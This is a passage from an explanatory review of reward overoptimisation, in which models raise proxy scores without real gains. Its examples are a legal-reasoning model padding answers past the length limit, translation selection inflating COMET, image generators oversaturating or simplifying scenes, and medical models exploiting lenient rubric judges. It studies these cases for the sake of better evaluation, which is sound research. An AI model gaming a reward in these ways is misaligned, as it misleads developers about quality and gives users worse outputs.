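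Plotting a full curve for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores a good response above a bad one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how well such benchmarks predict overoptimisation. They used each of 14 publicly available reward models to select answers to mathematics problems, from up to 1,024 candidates per problem.

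Maths problems have known answers, so researchers could measure the target by accuracy as well as with a gold model. They fitted one curve to the proxy score and another to the target, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the target curve. A value near zero means the proxy score was a reliable guide to the target throughout. Measuring this ratio took over 500,000 model runs per reward model.

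The team then built 16 versions of the benchmark and checked how closely each version's scores correlated with this measure. The table gives r² (the squared correlation) for four of these versions and two language models whose answers the reward models selected, with accuracy as the target.

| Correct answers in the benchmark | Wrong answers in the benchmark | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama3-8B-Instruct |
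|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

The first row reproduces the mathematics part of RewardBench, and its scores had almost no predictive value. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because they skipped steps, while those written by a language model averaged 407. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising an answer's style without judging the mathematics. Matching the styles and drawing answers from many models removed most of this shortcut.

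The benchmark version that best predicted overoptimisation under best-of-n was not the best predictor for reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to monitor the measure but not maximise it. Their reinforcement-learning comparisons covered only nine or ten reward models, so small differences between benchmark versions may not be reliable.

Wen and colleagues found a stronger link. Benchmark accuracy correlated with the success of best-of-n at 0.75 (r² of 0.57) and with the success of reinforcement learning at 0.64 (r² of 0.41). They defined success as the gold-score gain from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. Their ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in how many labels the team had reversed, so the conditions were close to ideal for an accuracy test. The 14 models in the mathematics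 study came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

Even in this favourable case, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. The most informative test for best-of-n was whether a reward model could tell middling responses from poor ones, while for reinforcement learning, which pushed the system further, it was whether the model could tell very good responses from middling ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also report in *RewardBench 2* that progress on reward-model benchmarks has not brought matching progress in the tasks for which developers use reward models.

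### A case with known answers

The legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* also compared a proxy reward with answer accuracy, but its proxy did not measure correctness. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions for 476 steps. They tested it on 84 held-out questions at three points early in training.

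| Training step | KL divergence (approx.) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell at each point, without the initial rise seen in gold-model curves. There was some sign of this before training, when answers that scored higher on a similar measure of legal style, which depended mostly on length, were already slightly less likely to be correct.

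The fall from 0.500 to 0.333 is a difference of 14 questions out of 84, from a single training run. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, the drop is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but not a very unlikely one. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would also score about 0.500, so the model had shown little legal skill before the drop.

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 0.072, far worse than guessing, mostly because responses lacked an answer. The model had to finish with a line giving its answer, and the share of responses with that line fell from 90% to 11%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, so the model reached the limit before giving its answer. Among the roughly 35 responses that included an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before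 training. On the smaller test set, this figure fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% is based on only five responses with an answer.

The run clearly shows that the proxy reward encouraged useless responses, but not that the model became worse at legal reasoning. Retesting the trained model with a higher length limit and reporting the share of missing answers at every checkpoint would each help to distinguish useless responses from worse reasoning.

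### Training, selection and prompt search

Developers can also raise a proxy reward by prompt search, in which they or a program repeatedly revise the system's instructions and keep the version that scores best. Training, best-of-n selection and prompt search can all exploit the same flaw in a scorer. If the scorer overrates long answers, training makes the model more likely to write them, best-of-n selection picks them, and prompt search may add an instruction to elaborate.

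KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, as the earlier OpenAI summarisation study had also found. Its gold score also began to fall at a higher KL divergence. The two methods gave much more similar results at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

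Where the scorer makes errors also matters. Wahi works through an imaginary system with five possible outputs and an average target score of 0.31 before optimisation. The example compares best-of-n with simplified stand-ins for training and prompt search. The training stand-in can shift probability freely among the outputs, while the prompt-search stand-in can shift it only in one direction and by a limited amount.

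A system that cannot concentrate on certain outputs is protected only from the scorer's errors on those outputs. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, training raises the target to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n raises the target to 0.68, but with thousands of samples it almost always finds the rarest output, and the target drops to 0.10. Prompt search cannot concentrate on that output and ends at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the target falls from the start under both training and best-of-n, and prompt search ends at only 0.04.

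The methods also need different checks. In best-of-n, limiting the number of samples also caps the KL divergence. Training can make previously improbable answers common, and the change is hard to see in the model's parameters. Anyone can read a revised prompt, but a short edit can change behaviour greatly and affects every later input, so limiting the number of edits does not cap the KL divergence.

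### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model defines the target in these experiments, so its mistakes count as correct. If it scores long answers too highly, a proxy trained on its labels learns to do the same. The optimised system then writes longer answers and both scores rise, even if a human reader would find the answers padded.

The risk is greater when the gold and proxy models share an origin. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies on the GPT-3 architecture, and warned that correlations between reward models might mean their results don't apply to real settings. Aouad and colleagues avoided a shared base model by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. But the proxies still learned only from the gold model's labels, including any errors in them.

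A gold-model experiment also does not measure the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao et al. mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those human choices would have given this behaviour a high score.

A fall in the gold score can also mislead, because strong optimisation produces unusual responses, and the gold model's training data may have included as few of these as the proxy's did. Researchers need to read a sample of the responses to find out whether they are worse.

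When a task has correct answers, gains can be checked directly against accuracy. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with a gold model as the target and reached similar conclusions. For the MetaMATH model, the best benchmark version had an r² of 0.877 with the gold model and 0.943 with accuracy, compared with 0.015 and 0.032 for the RewardBench version. However, the researchers chose that gold model because it selected the most correct answers, and a team working on summaries or essays can't choose a gold model this way because it has no answer key.

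## Do other automatic metrics rise with the optimised one?

Machine translation and image generation both have many automatic metrics, so researchers can optimise a system for one metric and see how the others change. In both fields, metrics that resemble the optimised one tend to rise with it, while metrics of a different kind often stay flat or fall. A fall can mean that the outputs got worse, or that the falling metric measures their quality poorly.

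Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that automatic metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take an output and return a score that should agree with human judgement. From about 2016, researchers trained text generators to maximise word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, and some systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Even so, research on metrics and research on reward models rarely draw on each other. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, fewer than 10% of cited papers came from the other field.

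### Choosing translations by one metric

Like BLEU, chrF measures a translation's overlap with a human reference, but in short sequences of characters instead of words. Newer neural metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET and BLEURT compare a translation with a reference, CometKiwi uses only the source sentence, and xCOMET and MetricX have versions with and without a reference.

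Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave metric interference its name and a formal definition. In ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores a source sentence x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference r. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, so the score becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where M′ is either M or a metric with similar quirks. The interference is direct when M′ picks the translation that the user receives. It is indirect when M′ shapes the system earlier, for example by selecting its training data.

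In the team's main experiment, the translation model Tower-v2-7B wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence and a metric chose one. COMET needs a reference, which a working translation system doesn't have, so the other candidates served as stand-ins. Each candidate y received the score

(1/20) Σ COMET(y, y′), summed over the candidates y′

and the highest-scoring candidate won. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, favours the translation that is most similar to the others according to COMET. It is a form of best-of-n in which the proxy reward is agreement with the other candidates.

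The table gives results for English-to-Chinese translation. In greedy decoding, the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next word, without using a metric. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| System | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| 7B, chosen by COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
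| 7B, chosen by BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| 7B, chosen by chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| 7B, chosen by BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| 70B, greedy | 43.66 | 45.03 | 87.32 | 72.90 | 81.22 | 87.73 | 1.36 |

Selecting translations by COMET improved COMET and three other neural metrics, but lowered chrF by 3.5 points and BLEU by 4.3. Selecting by either COMET or BLEURT slightly lowered the other. In the three other language directions tested, selecting by COMET improved every neural metric, including BLEURT. The overlap metrics still fell, but by less, with chrF down about one point and BLEU down between one and three.

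With 20 candidates, choosing by BLEU did not raise BLEU above that of greedy decoding, because agreement with other machine translations is only a proxy for agreement with a human reference. With 50 candidates, BLEU selection beat greedy decoding, scoring 45.49 BLEU.

### An improvement that no metric drove

The last row of the table shows the gain from using a model ten times larger, without using any metric to select its output. Nearly every metric improves slightly, and only CometKiwi falls, by 0.01. Judged by COMET alone, picking among 20 candidates seems to help almost twelve times as much as using the larger model.

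Pombal and colleagues also compared the two improvements sentence by sentence. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences when the 70B model replaced the 7B model, and on about 63% when COMET selection replaced greedy decoding. In the second case, COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly 33% of sentences, so a minority of sentences produced the conflict between the averages.

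COMET selection also raised COMET by almost two points on average for translations whose chrF did not change. In an earlier calibration against human choices, a lead of that size between ordinary systems meant people would prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time, but that calibration no longer holds once COMET has picked the translations.

Some of the fall in word overlap may come from random sampling, which generated the candidates and makes less predictable word choices than the baseline's greedy decoding. A randomly chosen candidate would be a cleaner comparison, because it would differ from the COMET-chosen translation only in how it was selected. Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 50 increased the COMET score further, to 88.72, but chrF and BLEU also recovered slightly, to 40.35 and 40.93. If stronger selection had been lowering the overlap, both should have dropped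 again.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different baseline. The study used CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations and compared it with a single random sample. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) rose until there were 16 to 32 candidates, then fell slightly. Optimising a neural metric may thus raise word-overlap scores at first, even where a comparison with greedy decoding shows a loss.

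### Why a related metric is a weak check

Developers who avoid evaluating with the metric they optimised often switch to another neural metric. Pombal and colleagues found that this gives limited protection against inflated scores. When BLEURT was used to select translations, COMET scores again rose disproportionately compared with chrF, though less so than when COMET was used. Neural translation metrics tend to have similar training data and architectures, so they share errors as well as strengths.

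The correlation between two metrics does not show how much of their agreement comes from shared errors. Across translations of the same sentence, COMET had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi. Selecting translations with COMET raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores, even though chrF correlated more strongly with COMET. The greedy baseline may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that COMET and CometKiwi have a common origin, a factor that also mattered when Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models from the same pretraining run.

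Optimising for a language-model judge can also lower another metric. When Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, its own rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

The problem also appeared in WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. Automatic metrics ranked a Tower system that chose its translations with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not. The English-to-Chinese entries showed the same mismatch between COMET and human scores on individual sentences.

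Researchers still sometimes select and evaluate with the same metric. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, studied which sentences benefit from generating more candidates, and used COMET for both in their main test. This is reasonable for predicting gains in COMET itself, but they warn that the results may not extend to other metrics. The translation model's uncertainty about its next words correlated with a sentence's total gain at 0.57 to 0.69 when COMET both chose and scored the translations, but at only 0.35 to 0.43 when CometKiwi chose and COMET scored. The researchers think part of this difference comes from using the same metric to select and evaluate, so interference can affect conclusions about when optimisation helps as well as how much.

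### Filtering the training data

Interference is usually milder when a metric only selects training examples. Pombal and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 translated sentences from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the other three each used the examples rated highest by one metric: CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. Compared with the random sample, filtering with CometKiwi improved every metric in all four language directions. For English to Chinese, it raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. Such broad agreement is good evidence that the translations really improved.

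The best filter is much harder to identify. On English to Chinese, the system trained on CometKiwi-filtered data scored highest on COMET, while the systems trained on data filtered by xCOMET and MetricX each scored highest on the metric that had selected their data. This was true even with the reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX, which were not used in the filtering.

Filtering with one metric can also sharply lower others. For English to German, xCOMET filtering raised the reference-based xCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91, but chrF dropped from 50.75 to 39.61, BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. An evaluation that used only xCOMET would have missed these declines. They are stronger evidence of a real loss than the COMET selection result, because COMET, a neural metric from outside the xCOMET family, fell along with the overlap metrics.

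### Correcting a distorted score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates the score the interfering metric would have given if it had not influenced the translations. They collected translations that no metric had selected and scored them with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. For a system that had used COMET to choose its translations, they replaced the actual COMET scores with the predictions.

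The test data were the human-rated translations from WMT24. The researchers compared the COMET-optimised Tower system with each of its competitors and asked how well each metric reproduced the human verdict. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a number between 0 and 1 for how clearly one beats the other, once from human ratings (p_h) and once from the metric (p_m). The metric's accuracy is the average of

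1 − |p_h − p_m|

so a metric loses marks for being too confident as well as for picking the wrong winner. The "strong systems" were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | Accuracy, all competitors | Accuracy, strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
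| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all competitors, the correction made almost no difference, though it helped a little against strong systems. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs and learning from all the other competitors' translations raised the overall accuracy to 0.8656. But the team compared these settings on the test data, so the gain might be smaller in a new competition. The test also covered only one COMET-optimised system.

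MintAdjust is limited because its inputs include other neural metrics that selecting by COMET also distorts. Using only word-overlap metrics as inputs lowered its accuracy to 0.6074.

Replacing COMET with another neural metric would not have improved the ranking, and using chrF instead would have made it much worse. A useful check therefore has to be independent of the optimised metric and also judge quality well.

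### Is a fall in word overlap a real loss?

A good translation can share few words with the reference, so a system can improve while its BLEU score stays the same. Tan and colleagues checked this by having four bilingual annotators rate English-to-Japanese translations of 50 passages from each of five Qwen2.5 models. For each passage, they rated one random translation and the one CometKiwi scored highest out of 1,024.

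| Model size | Human rating, one sample | Human rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. Annotators rated the 3B model with 1,024 candidates above a single translation from the 7B or 14B model. On BLEU and chrF++, a smaller model never scored above a larger one, however many candidates it had. In this case, the overlap metrics did not reflect a large improvement.

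English to Icelandic gave the opposite result. As the number of candidates grew, the overlap metrics, BLEU and chrF++, dropped sharply for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose steadily. The translations showed that the overlap metrics were right. The smaller models could barely write Icelandic, and some of their candidates switched into Chinese. For one passage, CometKiwi scored a single garbled Icelandic attempt at 0.30 and the winner among 1,024 candidates, which was almost entirely in Chinese, at 0.80.

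Several of the neural metrics were given a correct Icelandic reference and still gave higher scores to output that had switched to another language. Their agreement was weak evidence of improvement because they all missed the same error. An automatic language check would have caught it with little computation.

A fall in word overlap is therefore a reason to examine the translations. If they are fluent paraphrases in the right language, the fall probably matters little. If sentences are missing, invented or in another language, the overlap metric has detected a failure that the neural metrics did not.

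### Training one image model on different rewards

Image generation lacks even an imperfect equivalent of a reference translation, since a prompt such as "a photo of a cow" has countless good answers. Developers rely on models that score different aspects of an image. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards:

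- HPS, which predicts human preference and tends to favour attractive images.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the image.
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- A combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

Over about 3,000 training steps, the team tracked eight metrics: the three individual rewards, Aesthetic Score, PickScore (another predictor of human preference), DeQA (image quality), VQAScore (match to the prompt) and UnifiedReward (both quality and match).

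In the 1-billion-parameter version, training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised whichever score was used as the reward but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains. Training on HPS alone was the least stable, and its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

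The images changed in ways that fit these scores. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. A detector can find objects more easily in a plain scene, so simplifying the scene may raise its score without improving the image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2, a version of HPS. All four of their image-quality scores rose, including PickScore (from 22.42 to 22.62) and UnifiedReward (from 3.04 to 3.09), which had shown no upward trend in Janus-Pro. But the model followed prompts less well. Its score on UniGenBench, which tests detailed prompt requirements, fell from 61.30 to 58.77, and the share of requested styles that it reproduced fell from 83.90% to 75.20%. The two studies used different generators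 and training methods, so whether gains on HPS carry over to PickScore must depend on more than the two metrics.

### A flaw that no reward penalised

In the Janus-Pro study, the model still produced structural errors, or artefacts, whichever reward it was optimised for. These included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. They checked how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

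HPS was right 53% of the time, little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score only 42%. Grounding DINO was right only 58% of the time and ORM 56%, mainly because they gave both images the same score in most pairs. ImageReward, another preference model, was the most accurate existing scorer, at 68%. Averaging several of these scores would not have helped much, because nearly all of them were insensitive to the same flaw.

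Newer scorers can have similar gaps. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator for 500 steps on HPSv3, a later preference model. When given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the trained generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score. This is a single example, but it shows how a scorer that favours pictures of people can reward images that depart from the prompt.

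Hong and colleagues built an extra reward specifically for artefacts. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, then compute

artefact reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of its two possible answers. An automatic procedure rewrote the question repeatedly, using about 200 labelled images, until it separated clean images from flawed ones better. The final version preferred the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs. That figure may be optimistic if the test pairs overlap with the images used to refine the question.

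### Different benchmarks, different verdicts

The team also evaluated the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates the images for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt's intended meaning. The table covers Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

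| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
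| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + artefact reward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

For the 1B model, all three ratings rose under every reward, which looks like complete carry-over, but the metrics tracked during training suggested a much worse outcome. Training on Grounding DINO, for instance, lowered Aesthetic Score but raised GPT-4o's aesthetics rating from 0.379 to 0.440. The prompts and scorers both differed, so it is unclear from these results whether the ratings or the training metrics are closer to human judgement.

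The same rewards gave mixed results on the 7B model. HPS training lowered its consistency and realism, and Grounding DINO training lowered its realism and aesthetics. One possible explanation is that the 1B model initially produced many poor images, and almost any reasonable reward would make those less common. The 7B model had fewer obvious failures to remove, so the scorers' biases may have mattered more.

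A third metric, EvalAlign, measures how faithfully images depict reality. Its scores fell slightly under HPS and ORM for both model sizes. Reporting only the 1B results from WISE would therefore have given an unusually favourable picture.

Adding the artefact reward to the HPS and Grounding DINO combination raised realism for both models but lowered aesthetics, from 0.596 to 0.521 for the 1B model and from 0.676 to 0.588 for the 7B model. Hong and colleagues consider the drop acceptable because colours became less exaggerated. The WISE realism rating is not fully independent of the artefact reward, since both come from vision-language models judging whether an image looks real. Consistency is less closely related to the artefact reward, and it rose only slightly for the 1B model and did not rise for the 7B model.

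### Mixing several rewards

Combining rewards can keep a model from exploiting one scorer's errors when another scorer penalises what the first overrates. When Wang and colleagues combined HPSv2 with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, the UniGenBench score rose to 61.81, slightly above the original model's. The images were still oversaturated, but less so.

A comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests a similar benefit in translation. They reproduced an existing reinforcement-learning method for English-to-Chinese translation with 3B models. With a larger version of CometKiwi as the only reward, the trained model scored 22.9 on BLEU, against 30.4 for an untrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Its xCOMET score was also lower, at 69.79 against 70.94. With BLEU added to the reward, BLEU was 34.3 and xCOMET 71.98. Because that run optimised BLEU directly, the modest gain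 in xCOMET is better evidence of carry-over than the gain in BLEU.

A reward's influence on a mixture depends on both its weight and how easily the system can raise it. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards, separately and together. Of these rewards, HP and ICT each correctly predicted about 88% of human choices between images, HPS 73% and CLIP 60%. For each reward, the table gives the percentage of images that scored higher than the original model's image for the same prompt.

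| Training reward | HP | ICT | HPS | CLIP | Higher on all four | Lower on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 90.3 | 52.5 | 57.3 | 44.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| ICT | 36.8 | 57.0 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| HPS | 41.7 | 50.1 | 88.3 | 37.1 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 49.0 | 46.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| All four, equal weights | 52.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| The team's method | 85.2 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 43.6 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

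Although the mixture weighted the rewards equally, it behaved mostly like HPS training, and results on the other three rewards stayed close to 50%. Under the mixture, 12.7% of images improved on all four scores. This is a weak result, since about 6% would do so if the scores were unrelated and each had an even chance of rising. Yet all four average scores rose. Averages can hide such conflicts because large gains on some images can outweigh losses on others.

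Conflicts between metrics can also take time to appear, so an early test can miss them. After 200 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while HP and HPS had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

The team's own method sets a separate training target for each prompt. The original model generates 50 images per prompt, and the method keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Their scores become the target. The team reasons that some prompts allow higher scores than others, so a single high target encourages the model to exploit the scorers on prompts where good images can't reach it. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse and removes unreliable rewards, which left only HP and ICT in the final stage. The method produced the highest share of images that improved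 on all four rewards, but 83% still failed to improve on at least one.

As a different remedy, Wang and colleagues changed how the reward is used. Their baseline training method takes a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If all the scores lie between 0.300 and 0.302, this division turns trivial differences into strong training signals. The new method compares the images in pairs and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins. It raised the UniGenBench score to 69.46, and all four image-quality scores were higher than under any of the other rewards.

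The reason for this success is less certain than the result. A win rate also exaggerates trivial differences, since the better of two nearly identical images still gets a full win, and the new method also divides by the standard deviation. The improvement may come more from the scorer, a model that reasons about two images side by side. In Landesberg's experiment with chatbot responses, comparing responses directly also worked much better than grading them separately.

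Adding weak rewards does not necessarily improve results. Ten annotators preferred images from Ba and colleagues' method 80% of the time over images from training on a weighted mixture of all four rewards, but only 61% of the time over images from training on HP alone. HP predicted human choices best of the four, and adding the weaker scorers may have reduced its influence.

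## Do gains on a judge's score survive a different judge?

Much open-ended text, such as medical advice or an explanation of a research field, has no answer key, so developers often train models on a judge's score. Gains on that score usually carry over only partly to other judges. How much carries over depends on how accurately the training judge applies its rubric and on what the rubric leaves out.

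### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each training prompt has its own rubric, in which every criterion has a weight w. The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Positive weights go to desirable features and negative weights to features the answer should avoid. In a common version, the reward is

R = [Σ w g over positive criteria + Σ |w| (1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|

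which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The table shows a simple rubric and a judge's verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that young children have looser ligaments | 3 | Not met | Met |
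| Includes unrelated treatment details | −2 | Not met | Met |

The short answer scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and the long one scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The long answer scores higher despite its unwanted material because the explanation adds 3 points, while the unwanted material loses only 2.

*Rubric Dropout* includes a real training rubric for this question, with 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each. A response can meet both without telling the parent anything more about age.

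### Checking the gains with three more judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. On the model's responses before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

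Every 25 training steps, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8, the rate is 40%.

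| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The problem also occurred in larger models. The medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

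Even so, some of the gain carried over. In the 7-billion-parameter medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so it can be high while the model is still better than it was at the start. It can also rise partly because real improvement slows down, so that the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits.

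Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel judge rejects it. That holds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. The team compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, measuring agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits behind its 15–21% may have been correct. The panel was also not fully independent, because OpenAI made both training judges and GPT-5.4.

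HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results. GPT-4.1 graded the models on 1,000 of its conversations. The original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

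### How judges misapply a rubric

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six kinds.

| Grading error | Invented example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a two-part requirement | The criterion requires a dose and a frequency, and the answer gives only the dose | 32.9% |
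| Accepts too few items | The criterion requires three symptoms, and the answer lists two | 3.1% |
| Credits a claim that the answer only implies | The criterion requires "rare after age 7", and the answer mentions only toddlers | 17.9% |
| Accepts a claim without its required support | The answer recommends a test but omits the required reason | 16.6% |
| Accepts a related idea | The criterion requires loose ligaments, and the answer mentions weak muscles | 8.3% |
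| Accepts the right topic without the specific claim | The criterion requires a peak age, and the answer discusses age in general | 21.1% |

The most common error occurred even though the instructions told the judge to fail a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting each two-part criterion into separate criteria should make this error rarer.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but their mix of errors was nearly the same and barely changed during training. A second judge may therefore miss the same kinds of fault as the first. But both training judges came from OpenAI, so judges from other developers might make a different mix of errors.

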